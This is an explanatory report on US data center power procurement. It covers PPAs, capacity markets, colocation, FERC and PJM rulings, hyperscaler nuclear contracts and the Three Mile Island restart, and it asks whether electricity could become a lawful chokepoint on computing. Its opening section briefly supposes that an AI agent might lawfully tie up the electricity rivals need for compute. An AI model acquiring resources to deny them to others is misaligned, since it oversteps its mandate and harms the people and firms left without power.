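# Long-term power contracts and colocation deals for data centers, and whether they could become a lawful chokepoint on compute

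## How data centers get electricity, and why it is scarce

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and can each draw as much electricity as a large city. Hyperscalers are the companies that run very large data centers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They have responded to a shortage of electricity in the United States by signing 15- to 20-year contracts with power plants, paying for closed nuclear reactors to restart, and building next to plants that already run. These deals have led to disputes before regulators over who pays and who is left without enough electricity. They also raise the question of whether a company, or an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions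 itself, over many steps, to pursue a goal), could lawfully tie up the electricity that others need for computing.

### What a data center has to secure

A data center on the grid needs four separate things: energy, capacity, transmission service and a physical connection. Different parties sell them.

Energy is the amount of electricity delivered over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 2,400 MWh a day. Plant owners sell energy into a wholesale market or directly to utilities and traders, and a retail supplier, usually the local utility, resells it to the data center.

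Capacity, measured in megawatts, is a paid commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it. Plant owners sell it separately from energy, so an old gas plant that runs fifty hours a year can still earn money by being available. On the largest US grid, operated by PJM, owners sell capacity through auctions, and retail suppliers pay for it roughly in proportion to their customers' demand at the grid's peak.

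Transmission service is the right to move power across the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Its *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes the two forms of transmission service that PJM offered at the time. With network service, a customer such as a utility names the plants it will draw on and the demand it will serve. PJM must then include that demand in its grid planning, and the charge depends on how high that demand is during the zone's annual peak. With point-to-point service, the customer reserves the transfer of a stated amount of power from one place to another. The customer can choose firm service or a cheaper kind that the operator can interrupt.

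The physical connection is the line, substation and transformers that join the site to the grid. The local utility or transmission owner builds it after engineers study whether the surrounding network can carry the extra load. Power plants also need connections, and an interconnection agreement sets their terms. In PJM, this agreement includes the plant's capacity interconnection rights, which are the number of megawatts the plant may deliver to the grid as capacity. These rights matter for colocation, in which a data center connects at a power plant's site, on the plant's side of its grid connection. The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, has two units of 1,260 MW each. An agreement that FERC accepted in 2023 allowed the plant's owner to put up to 150 MW of data center load behind each unit, provided that the plant's capacity interconnection rights fell accordingly.

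A contract with a power plant normally covers energy and sometimes capacity, but it does not include a power connection to the site. A hyperscaler can therefore hold a twenty-year contract for a reactor's whole output and still wait years for a substation. A rival with a finished connection can buy energy through its supplier on the day it opens, without such a contract.

### How a wholesale market chooses which plants run

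PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It runs the market in which power plant owners compete, and it directs their plants minute by minute so that supply matches demand. PJM does not own the plants itself.

Each plant owner offers an amount of energy at a price. The operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough energy, except where that order would overload a line. The most expensive offer it needs sets the price paid to every plant running in that area.

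A hypothetical grid has three plants: a reactor offering 1,000 MW at $10 per MWh, an efficient gas plant offering 600 MW at $30, and an old gas plant offering 400 MW at $90. Demand is 1,500 MW, so the reactor runs at full output, and the efficient gas plant supplies the other 500 MW and sets the price at $30. If a hyperscaler signs a contract for the reactor's entire output at $60, the offers don't change, so the same plants run and the market price stays at $30. The contract moves money from the hyperscaler to the reactor's owner, and other customers lose nothing.

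Now the hyperscaler switches on a 300 MW data center. Demand rises to 1,800 MW, the old gas plant has to run, and the price goes to $90 for everyone. Connecting the data center directly to the reactor would give the same result. Demand on the grid would stay at 1,500 MW, but the grid would get only 700 MW from the reactor, so the old plant would again have to run.

In the short run, new consumption tightens the supply of electricity no matter who holds the contracts, so buying contracts for energy does not deprive a rival of it. Over several years the contracts may matter more, because they can determine whether an owner keeps a plant open or builds another, and because an owner who has committed a plant's capacity to one buyer cannot sell it to a second.

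### Federal and state authority

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over these sales. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. State agencies largely regulate retail sales and local distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act*. The Act defines a wholesale sale as a sale for resale, so a plant owner makes a wholesale sale when it sells to a utility, and the utility makes a retail sale when it supplies a data center that uses the power itself.

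Colocation falls on both sides of this line because the data center is a retail customer, while the plant beside it connects to an interstate grid under a federal agreement. In its December 2025 ruling on PJM's colocation rules, FERC declined to decide who has jurisdiction over the connection of the retail loads themselves.

Two sections of the Act govern how the federal terms change. Under section 205, a utility files its own terms. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* notes that "public utility" here includes grid operators, and that the filer must justify the change. The terms must be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. FERC can accept or reject the filing but has little room to substitute its own terms. In June 2024, PJM used section 205 to ask FERC to approve an amended agreement that would raise the colocated load at Susquehanna from 300 to 480 MW. FERC rejected the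 amendment that November.

Section 206 lets FERC replace terms already in force, either on a complaint or on its own initiative, but only after it finds them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. In February 2025 it ordered PJM and the owners of PJM's transmission lines to justify the colocation provisions of PJM's tariff, the public document that holds its rates and rules. In December it found those provisions unjust and unreasonable and ordered PJM to rewrite them. Anyone who relies on today's rules therefore takes the risk that FERC will change them.

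### From megawatts to accelerators

In March 2025, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis ran 200,000 accelerators on about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per accelerator, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At this ratio, 1 MW supports about 670 accelerators, and the extra 180 MW in the Susquehanna filing would have supported about 120,000.

The biggest sites now have several times the power capacity of Colossus. In November 2026, the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 MW, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

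These numbers refer to IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, and exclude cooling. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. Oracle's planned campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, fits the higher multiple. TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* gives 902 MW for the computers and 1.3 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) in total.

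New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would thus run between 690,000 and 830,000 accelerators of the kind in Colossus, depending on whether the 1.5 kW already includes cooling. This range is rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three sites is also uncertain. The count also depends on the chip, since newer ones draw more power and do more work. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024.

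Actual consumption is much lower than 1.5 kW per chip. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) puts the average draw of a server with four graphics chips at just over 2 kW at its highest, or about half a kilowatt per chip before cooling. The main reason is that most AI servers answer users' requests, and operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will run at only 20% of their computing capacity on average in 2030, while servers that train models run at 80%, though they had little measured data to confirm either number. A data center therefore buys energy for its average use but needs a connection large enough for its peak.

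### Demand

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of MWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Using 649 TWh in a year means an average draw of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of the connection they ask for, because they keep spare equipment and shut parts down for maintenance, so Smith and colleagues double the average draw to get 148 GW of grid connections. They acknowledge that the figure of one-half is poorly documented.

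Their model starts from expected chip shipments and leaves out limits on available power. It also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, which probably raises the total. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, started instead from data center projects under construction or in planning and reached a similar range, 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' worldwide consumption to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. The agency says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and chips make faster growth before 2030 less likely.

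Data centers are only part of the new demand. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, attributes about half of current growth to them and the rest to electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Smith and colleagues' figures imply that data centers will account for a third of growth through 2030. Before this increase, demand had hardly grown for some 25 years, which left the power industry, in Gramlich's words, "out of practice".

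### Waiting times

Electricity for data centers is scarce largely because data centers can be built faster than the grid can expand. A hyperscale data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. Major transmission upgrades often take 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and construct, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, and new power plants can wait 4 to 5 years in the queue for a grid connection.

The utility Dominion used to need three to four years to connect a large customer in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024 it added one to three years for data centers above 100 MW, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024). By March 2026 a Google executive put the wait in Virginia at ten years, according to Reuters' *Wait time to connect to the Virginia power grid climbs* (2026). Another Google manager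 said that one utility had quoted twelve years just to study a connection, according to Techzine. These are conference remarks by a customer that wants faster service, and twelve years is plainly an extreme case. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a veteran developer who could once get power almost anywhere within a year. It estimates that upgrades and connection take five to seven years or more, which is the safer figure for a large site in a crowded region.

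A data center building can be finished before it has power. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, two of Oracle's four data centers were already enclosed in September 2026, when the state's utility regulator closed its review of the transmission line without a decision. The transmission company had altered the project and added 564 documents during the review. It refiled within days, but the legal time limit for the review started over, and full power may not arrive until April 2029.

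Part of the queue consists of duplicate or speculative requests. Developers had requested 1,066 GW of connections for US data centers by August 2026, according to a figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. That is about ten times what Smith and colleagues expect data centers to add between 2024 and 2030. Many developers file the same project with several utilities and build wherever they can get power first. Others hold a place in the queue hoping to sell it. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the total. When Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require financial commitments from applicants, the data center load it rated highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW.

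Removing the duplicates would shorten the studies but would not add any lines or plants, and PJM's latest capacity auction still fell short of its reliability target. In the meantime, some data centers accept a provisional connection, which lets the utility interrupt their supply when the grid is under strain. Gramlich expects that some customers will not get the full service they want until the system catches up with demand.

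### When scarcity becomes a chokepoint

A shortage raises prices and delays projects, but it does not by itself give anyone control. As a working definition, an input is a chokepoint when four conditions hold together:

- the input is necessary;
- one party holds enough of it;
- others lack substitutes that they can obtain in time;
- the holder may lawfully withhold it.

Computing requires electricity, but controlling enough of it to restrict computing across the whole country would be very hard. Susquehanna, running at full power for a year, would produce 22 TWh, or about 0.4% of the US electricity use that Smith and colleagues' percentages imply for 2030. No plausible set of reactor contracts would control the country's electricity supply. A strong position is easier to imagine in one region for a few years, where a single company might hold the spare capacity or the few sites that utilities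 can connect soon. Even a temporary position could matter, because a substitute that arrives in seven years is of little use to an AI developer whose rivals can build in two.

The four things a data center buys may fall under different legal rules. The law bars transmission providers from unduly favoring one customer over another. Whether a company that has bought a plant's output owes its competitors anything is a separate question, and FERC can revise some of the terms on which the company holds that output. The remaining question is whether contracts for plants, colocation and grid connections could meet all four conditions in the same place at the same time.

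## Long-term power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output, or to settle against the market price of that output. The buyer gets a predictable price for fifteen or twenty years, and the plant's owner gets predictable income that makes repairs and upgrades easier to finance. Some PPAs leave all of a plant's power available to the rest of the grid, while others reserve part of it for one buyer, even when the contracts cover the same number of megawatts.

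### What a PPA transfers

The owner of a nuclear plant can sell its energy, its capacity and its clean-energy attributes, together or separately. An attribute is the right to claim that one MWh came from a carbon-free source, and owners usually sell it as a certificate. A contract can also transfer only price risk. The parties then agree on who gains and who loses when the market price moves, and neither delivers power to the other.

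Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, has signed several kinds of contracts. In its third-quarter results, Constellation (2026) reports a 20-year sale of energy, capacity and attributes from 270 MW of its existing reactors, starting in 2028. It has not named the buyer.

Meta's 20-year contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois seems to transfer less. Constellation (2025) describes it as a PPA for the plant's output of 1,121 MW, starting in June 2027, but says that the plant will keep supplying the local grid and that Meta is buying the clean-energy attributes to match its own electricity use. Other companies can no longer buy those attributes, but they don't need them to run a data center.

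In a physical PPA, the seller delivers energy to the buyer at an agreed point on the grid. The power mixes with everyone else's, so delivery is largely a matter of accounting. The data center still needs a retail supplier, so Amazon's 690 MW contract with Constellation for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland comes with a retail supply agreement. Constellation can offer both because it runs a large retail business as well as power plants.

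Where a utility has a monopoly on retail sales, the buyer has to go through the utility and its regulator. Oracle announced in October 2026 that it would subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach, a two-reactor plant in Wisconsin, if the state's Public Service Commission approves. According to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026), Oracle says it will absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs that would otherwise fall on the state's utility customers. The company did not announce how many megawatts it would get.

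### How a financial contract settles

A financial PPA works as a bet on the market price that cancels out the buyer's exposure to that price. The parties agree on a strike price, and for the energy that the contract covers, the buyer pays the seller:

(strike price − market price) × MWh

When the result is negative, the seller pays the buyer.

Suppose a contract covers 100 MW of a reactor that produces 90% of its maximum output over the year. The contract then covers 788,400 MWh (100 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). At an illustrative strike price of $80 per MWh, the buyer pays about $23.7 million for the year if the market price averages $50, and receives about $31.5 million if it averages $120.

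The buyer's data center gets its electricity from the grid like any other customer. If it uses the same 788,400 MWh at the same market price, its energy bill is $39.4 million in the cheap year and $94.6 million in the expensive one. After the settlement, the buyer's net cost is $63.1 million in either year, or $80 per MWh.

These payments take no power away from anyone, since the reactor still sells its whole output into the market. The owner also has little reason to withhold output. If the contract covers actual output, the owner earns the market price plus the difference, a total of $80, for every MWh the reactor produces. The owner would forgo that income by shutting the reactor down to make power scarcer for the buyer's rivals.

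A rival without a contract pays more when prices rise. In the $120 year, it pays $31.5 million more than the contract holder for the same energy. At the ratio of accelerators to power at xAI's Colossus, 100 MW supports about 67,000 accelerators. These would cost $2 billion at an illustrative $30,000 each, or $400 million a year over five years. The extra electricity cost is about 8% of that annual cost, which would hurt a company with thin margins but would not stop it from computing.

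The contract may not cancel the buyer's exposure exactly, because electricity prices differ from place to place. Suppose the contract settles at the reactor's local price of $50 per MWh, but a congested line has pushed the price at the data center to $65. The buyer pays $65 for its energy and $30 in settlement, for a total of $95 instead of the contract price of $80. Hyperscalers therefore have a reason to prefer contracts that settle near their own sites, which concentrates their buying in the regions where data centers already cluster.

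### Who bears the risk of an outage

A contract can tie the seller to one plant or let the seller supply power from anywhere. Constellation's 270 MW sale is "unit-contingent", so the seller owes energy only when the reactors named in the contract are running. If a reactor stops, the buyer has to get its power elsewhere at the market price.

Google has a different arrangement with Constellation for 2,700 MW, which Constellation calls a "financial energy load following agreement". In a load-following contract, the amount of energy rises and falls with the customer's demand, and no single plant has to produce it.

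The difference can be expensive. If a reactor stops for 30 days during a heat wave and the market price averages $200 per MWh, a buyer with a 100 MW unit-contingent contract at $80 per MWh has to replace 72,000 MWh and pays $8.6 million more than it had planned. Under a financial contract at the same price that does not depend on the plant's output, the seller owes the buyer that $8.6 million.

A contract without a named plant is also harder for an outsider to trace. Anyone can see that a rival has bought part of Calvert Cliffs, but if the seller can supply the power from anywhere in its fleet, the contract does not identify any plant as taken. A purely financial contract does not reserve any plant.

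### Google's contracts with Constellation

On 6 October 2026, Google and Constellation announced two contracts that together cover 3,590 MW in PJM. The first is a 20-year PPA for 890 MW of new output from 11 existing reactors at six sites in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation will raise the reactors' output (an "uprate") by installing more efficient turbines, steam generators and control systems. The second contract is a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW.

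Uprates avoid much of the delay of building new plants because the site, the reactor and the grid connection already exist. But the first uprate will not deliver power until 2028, and Google expects the full 890 MW only by the end of 2032, according to TechRadar's *Google signs billion-dollar deal to expand nuclear power capacity*. At 90% output, 890 MW would produce about 7 TWh a year, which is 1.5% of the growth in data center consumption that Smith and colleagues project between 2024 and 2030.

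Constellation puts its investment at more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million per new megawatt. The true cost per megawatt may be lower, since Boursorama's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions* (2026) reports that about the same sum will pay for 1,165 MW of uprates across the company's fleet, which would be $3.7 million per megawatt.

In October 2026 Constellation also signed a conditional commitment with the Department of Energy, which would guarantee a loan of up to $5 billion for the company's uprates, at an interest rate only 0.375 percentage points above what the US government pays. Google's contract gives Constellation income to repay such a loan, while taxpayers would carry part of the risk that it cannot. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, leaves out this federal role when he says that private investment alone is paying for this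 growth and that existing customers bear no costs.

The 2,700 MW contract funds no new output. Google says the contract gives Constellation's operating plants long-term revenue certainty and the power does not come from a specific source, according to Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US*. Constellation also owns a large fleet of gas plants, acquired with the power producer Calpine in January 2026. It would therefore be wrong to count the 2,700 MW as nuclear power.

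The companies say that this second contract keeps existing plants economically viable "without taking resources off of the grid". They are right about the grid, because the contract is financial and the plants still sell energy and capacity to PJM. The claim about viability is weaker at present prices. Constellation's net income nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to $1.84 billion, partly because PJM's capacity prices had risen. The contract would matter more to its plants' survival if prices collapsed in the 2030s.

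Neither contract prevents new data centers from tightening the market. If Google used the agreements to support 3,590 MW of additional demand, the uprates would supply about a quarter of it, and other plants would have to supply the remaining 2,700 MW. Google has agreed to cut less urgent consumption when the grid is under stress, which would reduce how much those plants must supply at those times. The companies have not announced how many megawatts Google would cut.

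### Paying for new output or buying what exists

Contracts with existing plants differ widely in how much supply they add. Amazon's contract at Calvert Cliffs covers 690 MW and supports an expansion of 190 MW, or 28% of that amount, due between 2030 and 2032. Meta's contract at Clinton supports an uprate of 30 MW, which is under 3% of the capacity the contract covers. Constellation signed further nuclear contracts for about 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, of which only 30 MW is new capacity, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

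A contract for existing output can still add to supply if the plant would otherwise have closed. Clinton is the best example. Constellation's predecessor planned to close it in 2017 after years of losses, and Illinois kept it open with a subsidy that electricity customers pay for. The subsidy ends in mid-2027, just as Meta's contract begins. Constellation says the contract essentially replaces the subsidy and supports a 20-year renewal of the plant's operating license.

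How much credit Meta deserves depends on what would have happened without the contract. The losses date from a time when electricity demand was flat, and a reactor that lost money in 2017 could be profitable in 2027. The same question applies to Calvert Cliffs. Amazon's contract will enable more than $3 billion of investment there, including improvements to the existing plant, and supports a future license renewal. The plant's present capacity is 1,790 MW (Mirza, 2026, *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*), and Amazon's contract leaves most of that output for others. No one has shown that the plant would have closed without the contract.

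Dominguez defends using existing plants because they can supply power quickly. He argues that the country could not build its data economy if every data center had to wait for a new power plant. He also believes that the United States is short of power mainly when demand peaks, and that many plants could produce more at other times. His company's offer to large customers, Peak+, therefore combines existing nuclear output with new resources for the peak, such as batteries or payments to customers who cut their use.

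This argument is sound for energy in ordinary hours, because a gas plant that is idle at night can run more, though this uses more fuel and raises prices. At the annual peak, however, a reactor already running at full output cannot produce more. The peak resources that come with a Peak+ contract therefore matter more to other customers than its nuclear megawatts do. Constellation also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells power from existing reactors.

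### When a capacity sale leaves less for others

Capacity works differently from energy because it concerns the few hours when the grid may not have enough power for everyone. In a hypothetical region, power plants can supply 10,000 MW at peak demand. Existing customers need 9,500 MW, and two companies each want to open a 500 MW data center.

If the region pools its capacity, both data centers can connect. The region is then 500 MW short at the peak, capacity prices rise for everyone, and the operator may have to cut off some customers. If instead each new data center has to bring its own capacity, the first company can buy the remaining 500 MW. The second company has to wait for a new plant or accept that the operator will cut its supply at the peak. The first company could buy the capacity years before its data center is ready.

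PJM is still closer to the pooled arrangement. It generally requires existing plants to offer their capacity in its auctions. If an owner has already sold that capacity privately, the sale mainly determines who receives the auction revenue, and the plant still counts toward the region's supply. But colocation can take capacity out of the pool, as it did at Susquehanna.

PJM's management has proposed a rule that would move the grid toward the second arrangement. Under the rule, Reuters reports, data centers would have to bring their own power or let the operator shut them off remotely when demand peaks. Google and Constellation present their deal as a response to this proposal. If the final rule lets data centers meet their obligation with existing plants, a company that buys up those plants' capacity could leave its competitors exposed to shutoffs. If only new supply counts, contracts for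 existing plants will not protect their holders, and companies will compete to build new supply instead.

The price of capacity in PJM has risen more than elevenfold since 2024. In November 2026 Talen, the main owner of Susquehanna, sold 750 MW of capacity. That is only about a fifth of the 3,590 MW that Google contracted for, but capacity is what PJM is short of. The sale leaves less for others if it takes plants out of PJM's auctions or counts toward one customer's obligation under a new rule. If the plants remain in the auctions as before, the sale mostly moves money between Talen and the buyer.

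### Collateral, termination, assignment and resale

A contract holder can keep electricity from others only if the contract lets it retain its right to the electricity and refuse to transfer or resell it. Hyperscalers and plant owners keep most of these terms confidential. Google and Constellation did not announce the price of their two contracts or the rules for ending, transferring or reselling them. Usual industry practice still shows what would give a holder this control.

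Collateral is money or a guarantee that protects one party if the other fails to pay. Suppose the buyer in the 100 MW example goes bankrupt with ten years left, and the market price has settled at $50 per MWh. The seller had expected $80 per MWh for another 7.9 million MWh, so it stands to lose about $237 million, before discounting for the delay. For 2,700 MW over 15 years, the same $30 difference would come to $10.6 billion if the full volume were always delivered.

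A seller will accept a promise to pay such sums from a company like Google, but it may ask a young AI company for a large cash deposit or a bank guarantee, or refuse to deal with it. On its August 2026 investor call, Constellation (2026) said that all the buyers of its latest 920 MW had investment-grade credit ratings. Credit requirements can thus keep smaller competitors out of the long-term market even if no buyer intends it.

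Termination clauses set out when a party may leave the contract early. Common grounds are failure to pay, bankruptcy, a very long outage or an uprate that misses its deadline. The party at fault usually owes the other the remaining value of the contract, as in the collateral example, so a buyer that no longer needs the power usually has to pay to leave when prices are low. When prices are high, the buyer will want to keep the contract because it is worth money, so contracts tend to stay with their holders when electricity is scarce.

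Assignment means transferring the whole contract to someone else. The other party normally has to consent, though many contracts make exceptions for subsidiaries and lenders. The right to refuse protects a plant owner from getting a customer that cannot pay. It also means an AI company may be unable to take over a rival's contract, even if the rival is willing to sell. The AI company may be able to buy the company that holds the contract instead, unless the contract also requires consent to a change of ownership.

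Resale matters most when the holder has more power than it can use. Surplus energy reaches others almost automatically because nobody can store a reactor's output for months. Whatever the holder's data centers don't use goes into the market, and the holder collects the price. To keep that energy from rivals, the holder would have to make the plant produce less, which a normal nuclear PPA doesn't allow the buyer to do. Some gas plant contracts, called tolling agreements, do let the buyer decide when the plant runs.

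Unused capacity is easier to withhold. If a rule requires data centers to bring their own capacity, a company could hold some for a site it has not yet built and decline to sell it in the meantime. It would give up the money from a sale, but its rivals would have to wait. A clause requiring the holder to use the capacity by a certain date or release it would prevent this. Whether the large nuclear contracts contain such clauses is not public.

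### How much of the nuclear fleet is under contract

Operating US reactors have a combined capacity of about 97,000 MW. The table counts announced long-term contracts between hyperscalers and these plants, and separates output that predates the contract from uprates that the contract supports.

| Buyer | Plants | Existing output (MW) | Uprates (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Clinton | 1,091 | 30 |
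| Meta | Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley | 2,176 | 433 |
| Amazon | Susquehanna | 1,920 | 0 |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs | 500 | 190 |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 0 | 890 |
| Google | Vogtle and Hatch | 0 | 96 |
| **Total** | | **5,687** | **1,639** |

The second row refers to Meta's January 2026 contracts with the power company Vistra for plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. In the Clinton and Calvert Cliffs rows, the announced totals of 1,121 and 690 MW are assumed to include the uprates.

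Hyperscalers thus have contracts for about 6% of the nuclear fleet's existing output, or 7.4% if uprates are added to both the contracted amount and the fleet's output. These figures exclude Oracle's subscription, whose size is unknown, and the closed reactors that Microsoft and Google are paying to restart, which are not yet part of the operating fleet. They also exclude Google's 2,700 MW, which would raise the share to about 10% if nuclear plants supplied all of it.

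No hyperscaler comes close to controlling the fleet. Meta holds about half of the contracted output, which is less than 4% of the national total, and at Clinton it may have bought only the attributes. The contracts are much more concentrated by region, with about five-sixths of the megawatts in PJM. Most of the new output in the table will arrive only between 2028 and the early 2030s, so the 7.4% measures commitments rather than present supply.

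The real share is probably higher, because buyers can keep their contracts secret. Constellation lets its customers decide when to disclose a deal, to protect their purchasing strategies. It sold 920 MW in the second quarter but has named only one buyer, the retailer Walmart, which took 176 MW. Boursorama reports that Constellation had contracted more than 8,500 MW in 2026 by early November. The Google and Amazon deals, the 920 MW and the 270 MW sale add up to 5,470 MW. That leaves at least 3,000 MW in other contracts, some of which may involve gas plants or buyers outside the technology industry.

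Constellation expects long-term contracts to cover about 45% of the output of its nuclear and geothermal plants by 2032, which for now leaves more than half of that year's expected output available. Its reactors produced 46,677 gigawatt-hours in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about 21,000 MW, or more than a fifth of the US nuclear fleet's capacity. A company looking for a large nuclear contract therefore depends far more on Constellation than on any rival buyer.

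## Restarting closed reactors for data center buyers

Hyperscalers are also buying power from reactors that had closed. Owners are restarting three closed reactors in the United States, with a combined capacity of 2,255 MW: Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania for Microsoft, Duane Arnold in Iowa mainly for Google, and Palisades in Michigan for two electric cooperatives. None was producing power at the end of November 2026. A restart can add supply that nobody else was using, but a contract for a plant's output does not secure its delivery to the grid, which turned out to be the harder problem at Three Mile Island.

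### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Unit 1 is an 835 MW reactor beside Unit 2, which partially melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Exelon closed Unit 1 in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas and because Pennsylvania offered no subsidy for carbon-free power, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Constellation took over Exelon's power plants when the two companies separated in 2022.

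In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the unit's energy, capacity and clean-energy attributes for 20 years. Constellation announced it would restart the reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The contract is in front of the meter, which means Crane will deliver its full output to the grid.

Constellation plans to invest $1.6 billion in the restart, or about $1.9 million per megawatt. That is 40% of what it expects to pay per megawatt for the uprates it is building for Google. Restarting is cheaper because most of the plant is still there. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) notes that the reactor "was never fully decommissioned". The department is lending Constellation $1 billion, more than 60% of the investment, so taxpayers share the risk with Constellation and Microsoft.

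The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, also has to approve the restart. The unit's old license would have run until April 2034, and Constellation has asked for an exemption and three license amendments that would let it operate until then. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), but it had not yet decided on the requests. Constellation says the unit will restart in 2027, a year earlier than it first planned.

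Even then, the license would expire less than seven years into the 20-year contract. Constellation intends to seek an extension to 2054, and roughly the last thirteen years of Microsoft's supply depend on that extension.

### Ready to run, but not fully connected

In PJM, the owner of a closed plant loses its capacity interconnection rights after a year unless it applies to connect a new plant. Unit 1 had been closed for five years, so Constellation had to apply again. In May 2025 PJM selected Crane as one of 51 projects for faster study.

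The study tested whether the network could carry Crane's output along with other plants' without overloading any lines. PJM calls a plant "fully deliverable" when it meets all the conditions for this. The results came in October 2025. PJM would count 803 MW of Crane's output as capacity only after transmission owners had completed 70 upgrades, according to PJM's *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026). The upgrades include hundreds of miles of high-voltage lines, some as far away as West Virginia, with completion dates as late as December 2030. A Constellation spokesperson confirmed that PJM had projected full deliverability for 2031, according to RTO Insider's *Constellation Asks FERC for PJM Tariff Waivers for Crane* (2026).

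Constellation could not solve this problem just by paying. PJM had approved the power lines before Constellation applied, and electricity customers are paying for them. Many were already years late.

The reactor would not have had to sit idle until 2031. PJM would have studied each year whether the grid could accept all, part or none of Crane's energy and capacity. Constellation's Joe Dominguez maintained that the unit would start in 2027 regardless. At an illustrative price of $300 per MW per day, 803 MW of capacity earns about $88 million a year. If PJM accepted none of it, Constellation or Microsoft would lose that money, depending on how their contract divides the risk.

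Microsoft's data centers could keep running in any of these cases, because they don't physically depend on Crane. The wider region would also have to do without a plant that was ready to run.

### The Eddystone rights transfer

Constellation used Eddystone, its plant near Philadelphia, to get around the delay. Two of the plant's units, of 380 MW each, burn oil and gas and are about 50 years old. Constellation had planned to close them on 31 May 2025, but on 30 May the Energy Secretary issued the first of a series of emergency orders to keep them available. Under later orders, the units did not count as capacity, so they could not sell it, and 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights went unused. The rights did not expire because the units had not closed.

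On 31 March 2026 Constellation asked FERC for permission to move these rights to Crane. Its *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026) explains that this could work, even though the plants are about 100 miles apart, because both send power over some of the same lines. Suppose one of those lines can carry 2,000 MW, and PJM has already allotted all of it, including 300 MW to Eddystone. Crane would add 250 MW, so it has to wait for a new line. If Crane takes over Eddystone's allotment, it can use the existing line. The exchange is not always one for one, because Crane also uses lines on which Eddystone had no allotment.

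Before an owner can withdraw a plant's capacity status, PJM's tariff normally requires the independent market monitor to check whether the change would create market power. The tariff also did not let Constellation change the source of Crane's rights at that stage of the study. Without waivers, Constellation would have had to withdraw its application and start over, which it expected to delay a new interconnection agreement until at least 2028.

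The market monitor objected that Constellation did not meet FERC's criteria for a waiver. PJM did not oppose the request but asked FERC to limit any approval to the facts of this case. FERC granted the waiver on 1 June 2026, finding that it would not harm third parties, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026).

The ruling lets Constellation transfer the rights but does not guarantee how much they will help Crane. PJM told FERC that it had not reviewed Constellation's analysis and that its own studies would determine the outcome. FERC wrote only that the transfer could "potentially" make Crane fully operational before the end of 2030.

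FERC's finding of no harm is plausible, though the transfer kept the whole benefit of Eddystone's rights for Constellation's own Crane reactor. Had Eddystone closed on time, those rights would have expired on 31 May 2026, freeing 760 MW. Constellation studied simply giving up the rights and found that the benefit would be too diffuse to solve Crane's problem, so other projects might each have gained a little.

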